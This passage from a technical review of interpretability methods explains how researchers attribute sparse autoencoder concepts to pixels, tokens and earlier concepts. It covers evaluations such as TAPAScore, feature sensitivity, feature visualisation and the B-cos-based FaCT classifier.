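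These scores measure whether the maps highlight the object, not whether the object activated the concepts. If a "train" concept depends on railway tracks, a correct map will highlight the tracks and score badly, while an incorrect map that highlights the train will score well. The insertion test is more relevant because it measures the concept's activation.

### Tracing a concept to earlier concepts

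The evidence for a concept can also be a set of concepts in an earlier layer. Kim and colleagues measure these links with Interlayer Concept Attribution (ICAT). They reconstruct the earlier layer from its concepts, run the model up to the later layer and calculate how well the result matches the later concept t:

S = Σ_i u_it cos(x̃_i, v_t)

Here x̃_i is the resulting activation at position i, v_t is the later concept's direction and u_it is its activation there. They then attribute S to the earlier concepts. With integrated gradients, the score for earlier concept q is

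ICAT(q → t) = Σ_p u_pq ∫₀¹ ∂S(αX̂)/∂u_pq dα

where u_pq is the earlier concept's activation at position p and X̂ is the reconstruction of the whole layer.

To compare attribution methods, they removed or added the earlier concepts in order of importance and tracked the highest cosine similarity with the later concept's direction at any position. On 100 ImageNet images, integrated gradients gave the steepest fall in similarity when removing concepts and the fastest rise when adding them.

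They report these results as curves, scaled so that the similarity with every concept present is 1. Some insertion curves rise above 1 because some concepts pull the activation away from the target direction. For example, if one concept adds (2, 0) and another adds (0, 1), their sum has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the direction (1, 0). The first concept alone has a similarity of 1, which is 1.12 on the scaled curve.

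This experiment used ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and concepts from k-means clustering instead of an SAE. Kim and colleagues switched to clustering because it reconstructed most layers better. At six of the eight layers they compared, the SAE's error was larger than the activation itself, so replacing the activation with zeros would have been more accurate. The result supports using integrated gradients to trace links between concepts in general, but it doesn't show that the links are accurate for SAE concepts.

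Gu and colleagues do trace links between SAE concepts. They connect a class-token concept to patch concepts in the previous layer with the score

σ_k = Σ_p |z_pk (g_p · w_k)|

where z_pk is the activation of patch concept k at patch p, w_k is its direction and g_p is the gradient of the class-token concept at that patch. This is gradient × activation with the sign removed. A patch concept that contributes 2 at one patch and −2 at another gets a score of 4, although its net contribution is 0.

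For one class-token concept, the highest-ranked patch concept was an "Elsewhere" concept, and others responded to colour and shape. To test the links between patch concepts and class-token concepts, Gu and colleagues changed the patches along a combination of the top-ranked concepts' directions, turned the result into an image and ran the model on it. The class-token concept changed in the intended direction 87% of the time. Because the test changed several patch concepts together, it supports the links as a group but doesn't confirm the score of any single patch concept.

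### Activation maps and logit maps

A map of where a concept is active also differs from a map of where it affects a logit. For the second, researchers compute gradient × activation separately at each position. In this example, the concept is most active on a bird's head but contributes most to the logit from the tail:

| Patch | Activation | Change in logit per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
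| Head | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Tail | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Sky | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |

The contribution map shows positions inside the network, so the pixels responsible for the activation on the tail may be elsewhere in the image. Finding them requires a second attribution, from the activation at that position back to the image. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues designed their network so that both steps are exact sums.

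*Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Šula, 2026) uses activation × gradient to improve the attribution maps that TransMM produces for a logit. TransMM combines attention weights with their gradients. Šula scores each patch by how active its concepts are and how they affect the logit, then uses these scores to strengthen or weaken the attention paid to the patch.

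Šula tested the method on chest X-rays, endoscopy images and natural photographs. The method improved on TransMM by 9.7–43.0% on a measure of correlation between the map's scores and changes in the model's output, and by 1.8–10.8% on a pixel-removal test. Neither the activations nor the gradients were enough on their own. These results are evidence that SAE concepts can help explain a logit, but the final map combines many concepts, so it can't show what activated any one of them.

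### Which earlier tokens activate a concept

Most language models process text from left to right, so a concept's activation at one token can depend on that token and any earlier one. Highlighting the tokens where the concept is active may therefore mark only the last word of the relevant phrase.

The current token alone is enough to activate some concepts. Researchers can find candidate tokens from the weights alone, by taking the dot product of each token's embedding (its initial vector) and the concept's direction in the SAE's encoder. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses this product to estimate which tokens activate a concept. It also points out that some concepts affect where the model attends without matching any recognisable token.

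Golimblevskaia and colleagues also ran the model on each candidate token and kept only those that activated the concept. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate the computation of a feed-forward layer instead of reconstructing an activation. The method found at least one activating token for 58.8% of concepts in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. The remaining concepts may depend on context, or the method may have missed the right tokens.

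For concepts that depend on context, they calculate how much each earlier token contributed through each attention head:

contribution of token s to the concept at token t = a_ts × (f · W x_s)

Here a_ts is the head's attention weight from token t to token s, x_s is the activation at token s before the attention layer, W is the matrix that maps x_s to the head's output, and f is the concept's encoder direction.

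For a concept that represents "don't stop", an attention head at "stop" might place a weight of 0.8 on "don't", whose information matches the encoder direction with a strength of 5. "Don't" then contributes 0.8 × 5 = 4. If "stop" itself contributes 1 and the encoder subtracts 3, the activation is 2. Without "don't", the activation would be 0, but a display that highlights the tokens where the concept activates would mark only "stop".

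Golimblevskaia and colleagues keep the tokens that activate the concept or contribute unusually strongly to it, mask the rest and ask a language model to describe the pattern. One concept in Gemma-2-2B is active on many nouns with no obvious connection. The tokens that contribute to it include "the", "this", "former" and "latter", which suggests that the concept responds to things the text has already mentioned or clearly identified.

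The formula treats the attention weights as fixed, so it doesn't explain why the head attended to a particular token. The activation x_s may also contain information from earlier tokens, especially in later layers. A strong contribution from "latter" might therefore depend on the names of two people in the previous sentence. Finding the original words requires tracing the contribution back through every earlier layer.

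*A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026) attributes the important concepts to the activation that the SAE encodes, then attributes that activation to the input tokens. It uses six attribution methods for both steps. The result shows how much each token contributed to these concepts together rather than to each one separately.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues tested their method's descriptions by having a language model write new text from each one and checking whether that text activated the concept. Far fewer of these descriptions failed badly than those based on activations alone. Descriptions based on 24 million tokens of text were also competitive with standard ones based on 2.3 billion.

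These results show that the selected tokens help identify what a concept responds to, but they are only indirect evidence that those tokens activated it in the original text. A more direct test would adapt patch insertion to language by restoring tokens in order of their scores and measuring the concept's activation at the same position. Han and colleagues tested CaFE only on images and left text for future work.

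## Testing input evidence by editing and generating inputs

An attribution map is a hypothesis about what activated a concept, and researchers can test it by changing the input. Patch insertion is one such test, but it only locates the evidence. A patch showing a bird's striped belly contains stripes, a colour and a belly, any of which could have activated the concept. A more specific test changes only one property and compares the concept's activation before and after.

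A single edit is rarely enough to identify what a concept represents. Suppose researchers think a concept represents stripes. The table shows how the concept's activation would change under three explanations.

| What the concept responds to | Add stripes | Remove stripes | Turn a grey belly red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | Rises | Falls | No change |
| Any conspicuous marking or colour | Rises | Falls | Rises |
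| Traces left by image editing | Rises | Rises | Rises |

Adding stripes gives the same result in all three cases. Removing them reveals a concept that responds to editing itself, and changing an unrelated property reveals one that is too general.

### Image pairs that differ in one property

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used the image-editing model Flux2 to make two sets of image pairs. The first, synCUB, has 2,933 pairs of bird photographs that differ in one attribute, such as whether the breast is solid or spotted. Flux2 received the original photograph and another photograph showing the new attribute. The second set, synCOCO, has 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes in which one kind of object, such as a car, is missing from the second image. It contains only removals because adding objects would often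 have made the scenes implausible.

To decide which concepts should respond to an edit, the researchers compared concepts with human labels on the original photographs. They recorded only whether each concept was active. Since one concept may cover only part of a label, they matched each label to a group of up to three concepts and counted the group as active if any member was. Their matching method, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, has four steps:

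1. Choose the concept that best fits the label.
2. Remove the label from the images where that concept is active.
3. Choose the concept that best fits the labels that remain.
4. Stop when a new concept no longer improves the group's fit to the original labels, or when the group is full.

An F-score measures the fit. It combines precision, the share of the concept's active images that have the label, with recall, the share of labelled images where the concept is active. F1 weights them equally, while F0.5 favours precision. In this example, there are five images and the label applies to the first four:

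| Concept | Active on images | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| B | 4 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

With F1, the method selects concept C and stops because no labels are left to cover, but the result includes one wrong image. With F0.5, it selects A and then B, which together match the label exactly. In the experiments, groups matched the labels better than single concepts did, and F0.5 generally gave the best groups.

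### The TAPAScore

The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score (TAPAScore) measures whether the matched groups respond to the edits in the right direction. Let A be the group for the property that an edit adds and R the group for the property it removes. For each pair,

δ_add = max_{i∈A} ẑ_i − max_{i∈A} z_i

δ_rem = max_{i∈R} ẑ_i − max_{i∈R} z_i

where z_i is 1 if concept i is active on the original image and 0 if not, and ẑ_i is the same for the edited image. Each δ is 1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it stays the same. Averaging over all pairs gives

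TAPAScore = mean(δ_add) − mean(δ_rem)

Suppose four edits change a bird's breast from solid to spotted. If the "spotted" group switches on in three of the four pairs and the "solid" group switches off in two, with no other changes, the score is 0.75 − (−0.5) = 1.25. The maximum is 2 for synCUB but 1 for synCOCO, because the first term is always 0 for synCOCO.

The subtraction protects the synCUB score from concepts that respond to editing itself. If every edit switches both groups on, the two terms cancel. The synCOCO score lacks this protection, so a concept that switches off after any edit would seem to have detected the missing object.

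Recording only whether a concept is active also misses changes that leave it active, so a fall in activation from 5 to 0.1 counts as no response. Klotz and colleagues chose this binary measure because they don't want to reward a concept that represents different things at different strengths.

### Results by SAE type and model

The researchers trained four types of SAE on the final class token of CLIP and DINOv2, with 128 to 4,096 concepts. Besides TopK and Matryoshka SAEs, they tested BatchTopK, which limits the number of active concepts across a whole batch of images, and JumpReLU, which learns an activation threshold for each concept. The table shows how the TAPAScore changed as the number of concepts increased.

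| SAE type | synCUB, CLIP | synCOCO, CLIP | synCUB, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Falls beyond 512–1,024 concepts | Peaks at 256–512, then falls less sharply |
| BatchTopK | Closely follows the matching score, which peaks at 512 | Falls beyond 512–1,024 concepts | Fairly stable |
| Matryoshka | Closely follows the matching score, which peaks at 256 | Peaks at 2,048, but scores lower overall than the other types | Highest at the largest sizes |
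| JumpReLU | Roughly stable | Falls only at 4,096 | Peaks at 256–512, then falls moderately |

On synCOCO, the DINOv2 scores were more stable than the CLIP scores and fell only slightly at the largest sizes.

Klotz and colleagues conclude that moderate dictionary sizes work best, but the Matryoshka results for DINOv2 don't fit that conclusion. All these dictionaries are also small compared with the 32,000-concept dictionary that Fel and colleagues used for DINOv2. Overfitting may explain part of the decline on birds, because the reconstruction error of the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on test images rose as their dictionaries grew.

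A good match with the labels didn't guarantee a good response to edits. Larger TopK dictionaries, up to 2,048 concepts, matched the bird labels better but had lower TAPAScores. Across all SAEs, label match and TAPAScore were positively correlated on synCUB, but their correlation was near zero or negative on synCOCO. For example, the four top images for one concept matched to "sports ball" all show tennis, but one contains no visible ball, so removing the ball from a tennis scene might leave the concept active.

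The TAPAScore also dropped to near zero for an untrained SAE and for random activations, a basic check that some other measures failed. For example, a common score based on the similarity of the images that activate a concept barely differed between these controls and trained SAEs.

To check whether other concepts stayed the same, the researchers measured how often an edit switched the group for an untouched attribute on or off, which happened in 21% of cases on synCUB and 12% on synCOCO. They consider these rates low, but 21% is a lot for edits meant to change a single attribute. Some of the switches may come from shared concepts. If "yellow head" and "yellow throat" both rely on a concept for yellow, making the head yellow can switch on both groups. Switches in random directions cancel out in the TAPAScore, so the score can be high even when the concepts are not very selective.

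### Hiding a region and removing a concept

Sharma's aircraft study, described earlier, compared blurring the region where a concept was most active with setting the concept to zero. The full results for the eight concepts show that the two effects have little in common. Each row covers the 50 test patches where the concept was most active, and the logit is for the correct class.

| Concept and its main pattern | Logit fall, region blurred | Logit fall, random region blurred | Predictions changed by blurring the region | Logit fall, concept set to zero |
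|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1420, flap track fairings | 5.846 | 1.111 | 54% | 0.012 |
| 1589, cockpits of old warplanes | 4.765 | 1.205 | 38% | 0.081 |
| 2545, rear landing gear of the Boeing 737 | 4.303 | 0.827 | 4% | 0.073 |
| 2817, rear landing gear of the Dash 8 | 5.644 | 1.179 | 24% | 0.151 |
| 3807, windows of business jets | 4.221 | 1.240 | 16% | 0.038 |
| 3822, struts between biplane wings | 2.691 | 0.883 | 6% | 0.121 |
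| 3892, wing and engine area of the Boeing 747 | 4.629 | 1.008 | 22% | 0.237 |
| 6392, windows of airliners | 3.925 | 1.138 | 12% | 0.074 |
| Average | 4.503 | 1.074 | 22% | 0.098 |

Concept 1420 had the largest effect when Sharma blurred its region but the smallest when Sharma removed the concept itself. Over all eight concepts, the rank correlation between the effect of blurring a region and the effect of removing its concept is about −0.07, so the first is almost useless for predicting the second. No prediction changed when Sharma set a concept to zero.

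The size of the edit also mattered. Blurring only the peak patch lowered the concept's activation by 0.310 on average, compared with 1.578 for blurring the 3 × 3 block around it. Much of the evidence therefore lay in the neighbouring patches. Setting the concept to zero only at its peak lowered the logit by 0.007, a small change because the network averages 49 positions before it classifies the image.

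Both random controls are fairly weak. A random region may cover sky or runway, so blurring it may remove less of the aircraft than blurring the chosen region. A random concept from a dictionary of 8,192 is probably inactive on the photograph. Better controls would use another part of the aircraft and another active concept.

Sharma chose the eight concepts by hand from the 100 with the strongest top activations, because they were easy to interpret and covered different aircraft parts. These eight concepts make up 0.1% of the dictionary and may not be typical of it. For three of them, all 50 patches came from a single aircraft family. The study covers only one model, one layer and one SAE, and doesn't test weaker activations or groups of concepts.

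### Generating new text for a concept

For language models, researchers can generate new text that should activate a concept and count how often it does. Several methods described earlier generate this text from a description of the concept. If the text fails to activate the concept, either the description is wrong or the concept is unreliable, and researchers can't tell which from this test.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid this problem by generating text from examples instead of a description. They give a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, 15 short passages that activate a concept and ask it to write ten similar ones. The concept's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. When they added automatic descriptions to the request in early trials, the new text was less likely to activate the concept, apparently because some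 descriptions were too general.

Most concepts in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B scored well. Of the 1,347 concepts with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Tian and colleagues say that many interpretable concepts have poor sensitivity, though 82 is only 6% of the 1,347.

To check whether the generated text was at fault, people who didn't know where each passage came from compared it with passages that had activated the concept. They judged 79% of the generated passages that failed to activate the concept indistinguishable from these, compared with 83% of passages that had activated it. The difference is small, but the comparison included only 62 passages that failed and 24 that had activated the concept.

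Sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. It averaged 0.92–0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 concepts and 0.85–0.87 for those with about a million. Seven types of smaller SAE showed the same trend. Feature absorption could contribute, because larger dictionaries have more specific concepts.

These averages probably overstate the sensitivity of a typical concept, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare concepts and any that stayed inactive on more than 10% of their own examples once those examples were shortened. Together these filters removed 51% of concepts from the SAEs with 65,000 concepts and 79% from those with a million. Many concepts failed to activate when the only change to a passage was less context, so small changes to an input can evidently switch concepts off.

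High sensitivity doesn't show that a concept is specific, because a concept that is active on all text would score 1. Researchers therefore also need to test similar text that lacks the property, like the closely related inactive examples described earlier.

### Images optimised to activate a concept

Instead of editing a photograph, researchers can generate an image that activates a concept as strongly as possible. The usual method, called feature visualisation, starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the activation. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to SAE concepts by maximising

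a(x) − λ₁‖x‖² − λ₂TV(x)

where a(x) is the concept's activation on image x. The second term penalises large pixel values, and TV(x) penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. Random transformations at each step discourage fine patterns that activate the concept but mean nothing to a person.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that images optimised to activate a unit can be unrelated to how the network processes photographs. They modified an image classifier, Inception-V1, by adding a detector that distinguishes photographs from optimised images. One modified unit still responded to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation showed a doughnut because the unit responded to doughnuts in optimised images. Changing the visualisations of the whole final layer in this way lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

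An ordinary network is unlikely to contain this detector, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified Inception-V1. They generated an image optimised for each class and compared its activations, layer by layer, with those of real photographs. On their similarity scale, photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The optimised images scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network. There, an image optimised for "cat" was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. Similarity rose only in the last third.

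An optimised image also shows only where a function reaches its maximum, so the function's values elsewhere remain unknown. For inputs between 0 and 1, for example, x and x¹⁰ both have their minimum at 0 and their maximum at 1, but at x = 0.8 they equal 0.8 and about 0.11. Geirhos and colleagues prove that knowing which inputs give the highest and lowest activation isn't enough to guarantee accurate predictions for other inputs, even for functions much simpler than neural networks. This is a worst-case result, so the images may still be informative in practice. The researchers recommend using them to explore a network but not to confirm an explanation.

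Their experiments used ordinary network units, not SAE concepts, but the mathematical argument also applies to SAE concepts. Researchers could run the same layer-by-layer comparison on images optimised for a concept.

### Replies to the criticism

One reply is to start from a photograph x₀ instead of noise and keep the network's processing close to the original. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) maximises

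a(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where h is the network's activation at a chosen layer. With a suitable λ, the resulting images for a class were even more similar to photographs of that class, averaged over the layers, than the photographs were to each other. The penalty partly guarantees this, because it holds the activations at one layer close to those of a real photograph.

The paper also tested whether these images help people predict which of two photographs activates a feature more. Participants were right 58.4% of the time with accentuated images, 55.9% with top-activating examples and 50.3% with no explanation. The paper reports a statistically significant advantage, but the gain over top-activating examples is only 2.5 points, and each average has a standard error of about 5 points.

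Accentuation can also add evidence that wasn't in the photograph. Strengthening the "school bus" class in a picture of an iguana produced bus-like features, although the original picture had strongly suppressed that class. The researchers therefore use an attribution map to hide changes in areas that weren't important in the original.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations at several layers have the same distribution as those of real reference images, rather than maximising the activation. For units inside the network, it also weights each activation by its relevance to the unit. CLIP recognised the intended class in 66.6% of the images generated for a ResNet-50 classifier, compared with 12.9% for MACO, an earlier method, and 69.1% for real photographs. Participants in a 58-person study also found the images easier to understand, although the method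 still handles complex spatial arrangements poorly.

Images that are easy to recognise aren't necessarily more accurate explanations. For an internal unit, the reference images are the patches that activate it most, so the generated image can share their ambiguities. If all the top patches for a "stripes" unit show zebras, the generated image may show a zebra too. The relevance weights should reduce this problem if they are correct.

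### Optimised prompts

Text is harder to optimise because a token can't change gradually. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) first builds short prompts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, keeping the prompts that activate the concept most. It then replaces individual tokens, choosing some replacements with the gradient and others from the model's predictions. Compared with each of three earlier methods, it produced a stronger activation for 70–84% of 486 SAE concepts from Gemma 2 2B.

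The best prompts are often gibberish but can still be informative. Three raters, including one of the researchers, judged how clearly the prompts for 60 concepts showed the expected pattern. For an earlier method that doesn't require fluent text, prompts that produced stronger activation tended to be rated clearer (correlation 0.645). Adding a penalty for unlikely text made optimisation harder and didn't significantly improve the ratings.

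The raters could see an explanation of each concept and its top examples, so the ratings show whether a prompt fits a known interpretation. They don't show that someone could discover the concept from the prompt alone. The criticism of optimised images also applies to text, because a strange prompt may activate a concept through different computations than ordinary sentences do.

### Edits that change more than intended

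All these methods can produce unnatural inputs, so the same objection applies to them as to deletion tests. For example, removing a car from a street may leave its shadow behind or make the road look wrong. These methods can also change several properties at once. Blurring an aircraft's engine removes its shape, its texture and any airline logo on it.

Even carefully made image pairs have this problem. For synCOCO, Klotz and colleagues rejected 36% of the pairs that had passed an automatic check, mostly because part of the object was still visible. They then inspected every pair they kept. For synCUB, they inspected only the pairs the automatic check had flagged, and a later sample suggests that about 10% of the others are faulty.

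Faulty edits can lower or raise a concept's TAPAScore. If an edit fails to add spots, even a perfect concept for spots will not activate, which lowers its score. If the edit adds spots but also darkens the breast, a concept for dark feathers may activate and be mistaken for a concept for spots, which raises its score.

As a control, researchers could have the editor redraw each image without changing the property. Any response to this redrawing must come from the editing process, and they could compare it with the response to the real edit. Repeating the test with a different editor would also help, since two editors are less likely to introduce the same unwanted change.

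## A network built so that concept contributions and pixel maps add up exactly

Most of the methods described so far have to estimate how pixels activate a concept and how the concept affects a logit in a finished network. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues instead built an image classifier, FaCT (Faithful Concept Traces), with an SAE between two of its layers. The later layers receive only the SAE's reconstruction. The rest of the network uses a type of layer called B-cos, which makes the sums over concepts and pixels exact.

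But there is more than one exact way to divide a total, and FaCT's contributions don't always predict the effect of removing a concept.

### B-cos layers

An ordinary unit in a network computes the dot product of its input x with its weights w and adds a constant, called a bias. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, dropped the bias and multiplied the dot product by a measure of how well the input and the weights line up:

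output = (ŵ · x) × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B − 1)

Here ŵ is the weight vector scaled to length 1, cos(x, ŵ) is its cosine similarity with the input, and B is a number that researchers choose before training. Suppose ŵ = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4). The dot product is 3 and the cosine similarity is 3/5 = 0.6, so the output is 3 when B = 1, 1.8 when B = 2 and 1.08 when B = 3. The input (5, 0), which has the same length as x but points in the same direction as ŵ, gives 5 for every B.

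The output can never exceed the length of the input, and equals it only when the input and the weights line up perfectly. Training rewards a large output for the correct class, so it pushes the weights to resemble patterns in the images. A larger B increases this pressure but lowers accuracy somewhat. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) raised B from 1.25 to 2.5 on a dataset of small photographs. Accuracy fell from 93.8% to 92.4%, but the explanations became much better at pointing to the right picture in a grid of several.

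The cosine factor makes the unit nonlinear, so the network doesn't need ReLU. For any one input, though, the factor is just a number, and the unit multiplies x by a definite set of weights, |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B − 1) ŵ. In the example with B = 2, these are 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0.6, 0). A whole layer multiplies its input by a matrix of such weights, and a stack of L layers multiplies the matrices together:

f(x) = W_L(a_L) … W₂(a₂) W₁(x) x = W(x) x

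where a_j is the input to layer j. The matrix W(x) is different for every image, but for a given image it reproduces the output exactly. Each input number contributes its value times its weight in W(x), and these contributions add up to the output. Computing them takes one forward pass and one backward pass that treats the cosine factors as constants.

An input of zero can't contribute anything, which would rule out black pixels as evidence. Böhle and colleagues therefore represent each pixel with six numbers, its red, green and blue values and 1 minus each of them. A black pixel becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) and can contribute as much as a white one.

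### Why the SAE has no biases

FaCT's SAE has no offsets in its encoder or decoder and doesn't subtract an average vector first, because any constant would add an amount that belongs to no pixel or concept. If an image matches a concept's encoder direction with a strength of 5 and the encoder subtracts 3, the activation is 2, but the pixel contributions add up to 5. A constant in the decoder would cause the same problem for the logits, since it would change them no matter which concepts were active.

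ReLU and TopK avoid this problem because they either keep a value or set it to zero. This is the same as multiplying the value by 1 or 0, so both can be included in the matrix for that image.

The normalisation layers in the rest of the network also need changes. Böhle and colleagues removed the learned offsets from these layers. They also removed the step in batch normalisation that subtracts a stored average at test time.

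### The two sums

Let x_p be the activation vector at position p of the layer with the SAE. The SAE computes the activation of concept k there as

u_pk = m_pk (f_k · x_p)

where f_k is the concept's encoder direction and m_pk is 1 if the SAE keeps the value and 0 if it doesn't. The decoder then builds the reconstruction x̂_p = Σ_k u_pk v_k from the dictionary directions v_k.

The layers after the SAE are B-cos layers, so for this image each class has a definite weight vector g_p at every position, and the class's logit is y = Σ_p g_p · x̂_p. Substituting the reconstruction and grouping the terms by concept gives the first sum:

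y = Σ_k [ Σ_p u_pk (g_p · v_k) ]

The part in square brackets is concept k's contribution. It has the same form as the contribution before a final linear layer, except that the class's weights now depend on the image and the position. In this example, an SAE has two active concepts and the layer has two positions:

| Concept | Activation at position 1 | Activation at position 2 | Change in logit per unit, position 1 | Change in logit per unit, position 2 | Contribution |
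|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Yellow | 0 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Total | | | | | 2.2 |

The second sum comes from the layers before the SAE. They are also B-cos layers, so x_p = Σ_q M_pq I_q, where I_q holds the six values of pixel q and M_pq is a matrix for this image. Adding up the concept's activation over all positions gives

Σ_p u_pk = Σ_q [ Σ_p m_pk f_k · (M_pq I_q) ]

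and the part in square brackets is the contribution of pixel q. In the example, the pixel map for the wheel concept adds up to 3.

Position 1 supplies 67% of the wheel concept's activation but 83% of its contribution to the logit, so this map doesn't show what made the concept matter for the class. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also derive a contribution map, which weights each position by its effect on the logit. They saw no clear difference between the two kinds of map in their experiments, so they show the activation map.

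The same algebra gives an early concept's contribution to a late one, with the late concept's activation taking the place of the logit. In one example, an early concept for curves contributes 2.9% of the activation of a late concept for wheels. When both layers have SAEs, each layer's concepts account for the whole logit, so adding contributions from both layers would count the same evidence twice.

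### What the sums leave out or hold fixed

The matrix for an image contains several quantities that the network computed from that image. The sums use these quantities without dividing up the credit for them, and they leave out a few constants.

| Part of the network | Treatment in the sums |
|---|---|
| Cosine factors in B-cos layers | Fixed at their values for this image |
| Scale of the normalisation layers | Fixed |
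| Attention weights in transformers | Fixed |
| The SAE's choice of active concepts | Fixed |
| Position embeddings in transformers | Missing from the pixel sums |
| Constant scale and offset applied to the logits | Outside the sums |

Position embeddings are learned vectors that encode where each patch lies in the image. They affect a transformer's output but don't come from any pixel, so explanations based on pixels alone are incomplete, as Böhle and colleagues acknowledge. FaCT's transformer version starts from one of their pretrained models, so its pixel sums also omit the embeddings' contribution. Its concept sums include that contribution because the network adds the embeddings before the SAE.

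The constants applied to the logits matter less. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, the offset is about −6.9, so an output of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.1%. The offset is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which class has the highest logit.

### Accuracy and cost

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues trained SAEs on three frozen, pretrained B-cos networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and a small vision transformer). They trained them at several layers, with 8,192 or 16,384 concepts and, in most cases, 8 to 32 active at each position. The training vectors came mostly from the positions that contributed most to the network's prediction, which encourages the SAE to preserve what the classifier uses.

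Inserting the SAE lowered accuracy on ImageNet by less than 3% in every case, relative to the same B-cos network without it. This doesn't include any loss from using B-cos layers. Allowing more active concepts raised the accuracy, and early layers needed more of them than late layers to reach the same level. The SAE added little computation. DenseNet-121 took 104 seconds to process 50,000 images without it and 108–112 seconds with it.

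Results were similar on CUB, a dataset of bird species, where accuracy fell by less than 1%. Many of the concepts represented parts that many species share, such as beaks and legs. The earlier layer had more concepts for water and branches in the background.

### The C²-score

Earlier researchers measured whether a concept responds to the same thing in different images by comparing its map with hand-drawn outlines of object parts. These outlines cover only some parts of some classes. One of the datasets has none for a person's helmet or a ship's mast, so a concept that always picks out helmets would score badly.

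The C²-score uses DINOv2 instead. For each image I that activates concept k, it averages DINOv2's features over the image, weighting each pixel by its share of the concept's pixel map. This gives a vector E_k(I) that describes the highlighted region. The score then compares these vectors between images:

consistency_k = Σ_{I≠J} S_k(I) S_k(J) cos(E_k(I), E_k(J))

C² = average consistency over all concepts − consistency of a random concept

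S_k(I) is the image's share of the concept's total activation. Suppose three images have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The highlighted regions have a similarity of 0.8 for the first and second images, 0.6 for the first and third, and 0.4 for the second and third. Each pair counts twice, so the consistency is 2 × (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.6 + 0.06 × 0.4) = 0.41. If the regions were identical, the consistency would be 0.62 rather than 1, because the formula leaves out comparisons of an image with itself. This omission lowers the scores of concepts whose activation comes mostly from a few images.

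Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared FaCT's concepts with the individual channels of the same B-cos networks:

| Network and layer | B-cos channels | FaCT concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, Block 3 of 4 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-50, Block 4 of 4 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-34 on birds, Block 3 of 4 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-34 on birds, Block 4 of 4 | 0.32 | 0.58 |

FaCT's concepts were also more consistent than CRAFT's, but the score puts CRAFT at a disadvantage. CRAFT builds concepts for one class at a time, and images of a single class have similar DINOv2 features whichever regions the map highlights. A random concept has a consistency of 0.40 within a class, compared with 0.0005 across all of ImageNet. Subtracting this baseline removes CRAFT's unfair advantage, but it limits a perfect class-specific concept to a score of about 0.6, while a perfect shared concept can score close to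 1. The comparison with B-cos channels doesn't have this problem.

A high C²-score shows that the highlighted regions have similar DINOv2 features, not that the classifier relies on the concept. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues leave open how well DINOv2 suits different kinds of concept.

### What people made of the concepts

The score agrees with human ratings. In the study of 38 volunteers mentioned at the start, every participant's ratings of late-layer concepts correlated positively with the concepts' consistency, and for 20 participants the correlation was above 0.7. The volunteers rated 200 FaCT concepts and 60 B-cos channels from DenseNet-121, each shown as the ten images that activated it most, and found the FaCT concepts much easier to interpret.

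To test whether the pixel maps helped, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues showed each FaCT concept with the maps to some people and without them to others. The maps helped most with early-layer concepts. Ratings rose by 3 points out of 5 for a concept for plain backgrounds and by 2.5 for one for upward curves.

The average gain of about half a point is less certain than it seems, because the published comparison covers only concepts that averaged 2.5 or lower without the maps. Each version had only about four raters, so some of these concepts probably got a low rating by chance, and a second group would have rated them higher even without the maps. Comparing all 200 concepts would avoid this problem.

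### Deleting concepts in FaCT

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues next ran the concept deletion test on 50 ImageNet classes with eight images each, and recorded accuracy as well as the logit. Both fell faster with FaCT's contributions than with the plain gradient or Sobol indices, especially at early layers.

This is useful evidence because exact sums don't guarantee a good deletion curve. But both baselines were weak, because the plain gradient ignores how active a concept is and the Sobol indices were rough estimates, even with about 13 million runs for the 400 images at a single layer. Gradient × activation would have been a stronger baseline, and it takes only slightly more compute than FaCT's contributions.

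FaCT's advantage didn't depend on the always-active concepts described earlier, whose removal makes accuracy collapse. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues noticed during training that some concepts were active on more than 60% of activation vectors, and they preferred SAEs with fewer such concepts. They suggest this happens because TopK may keep selecting the same concepts and because an SAE without biases needs some way to represent the average activation.

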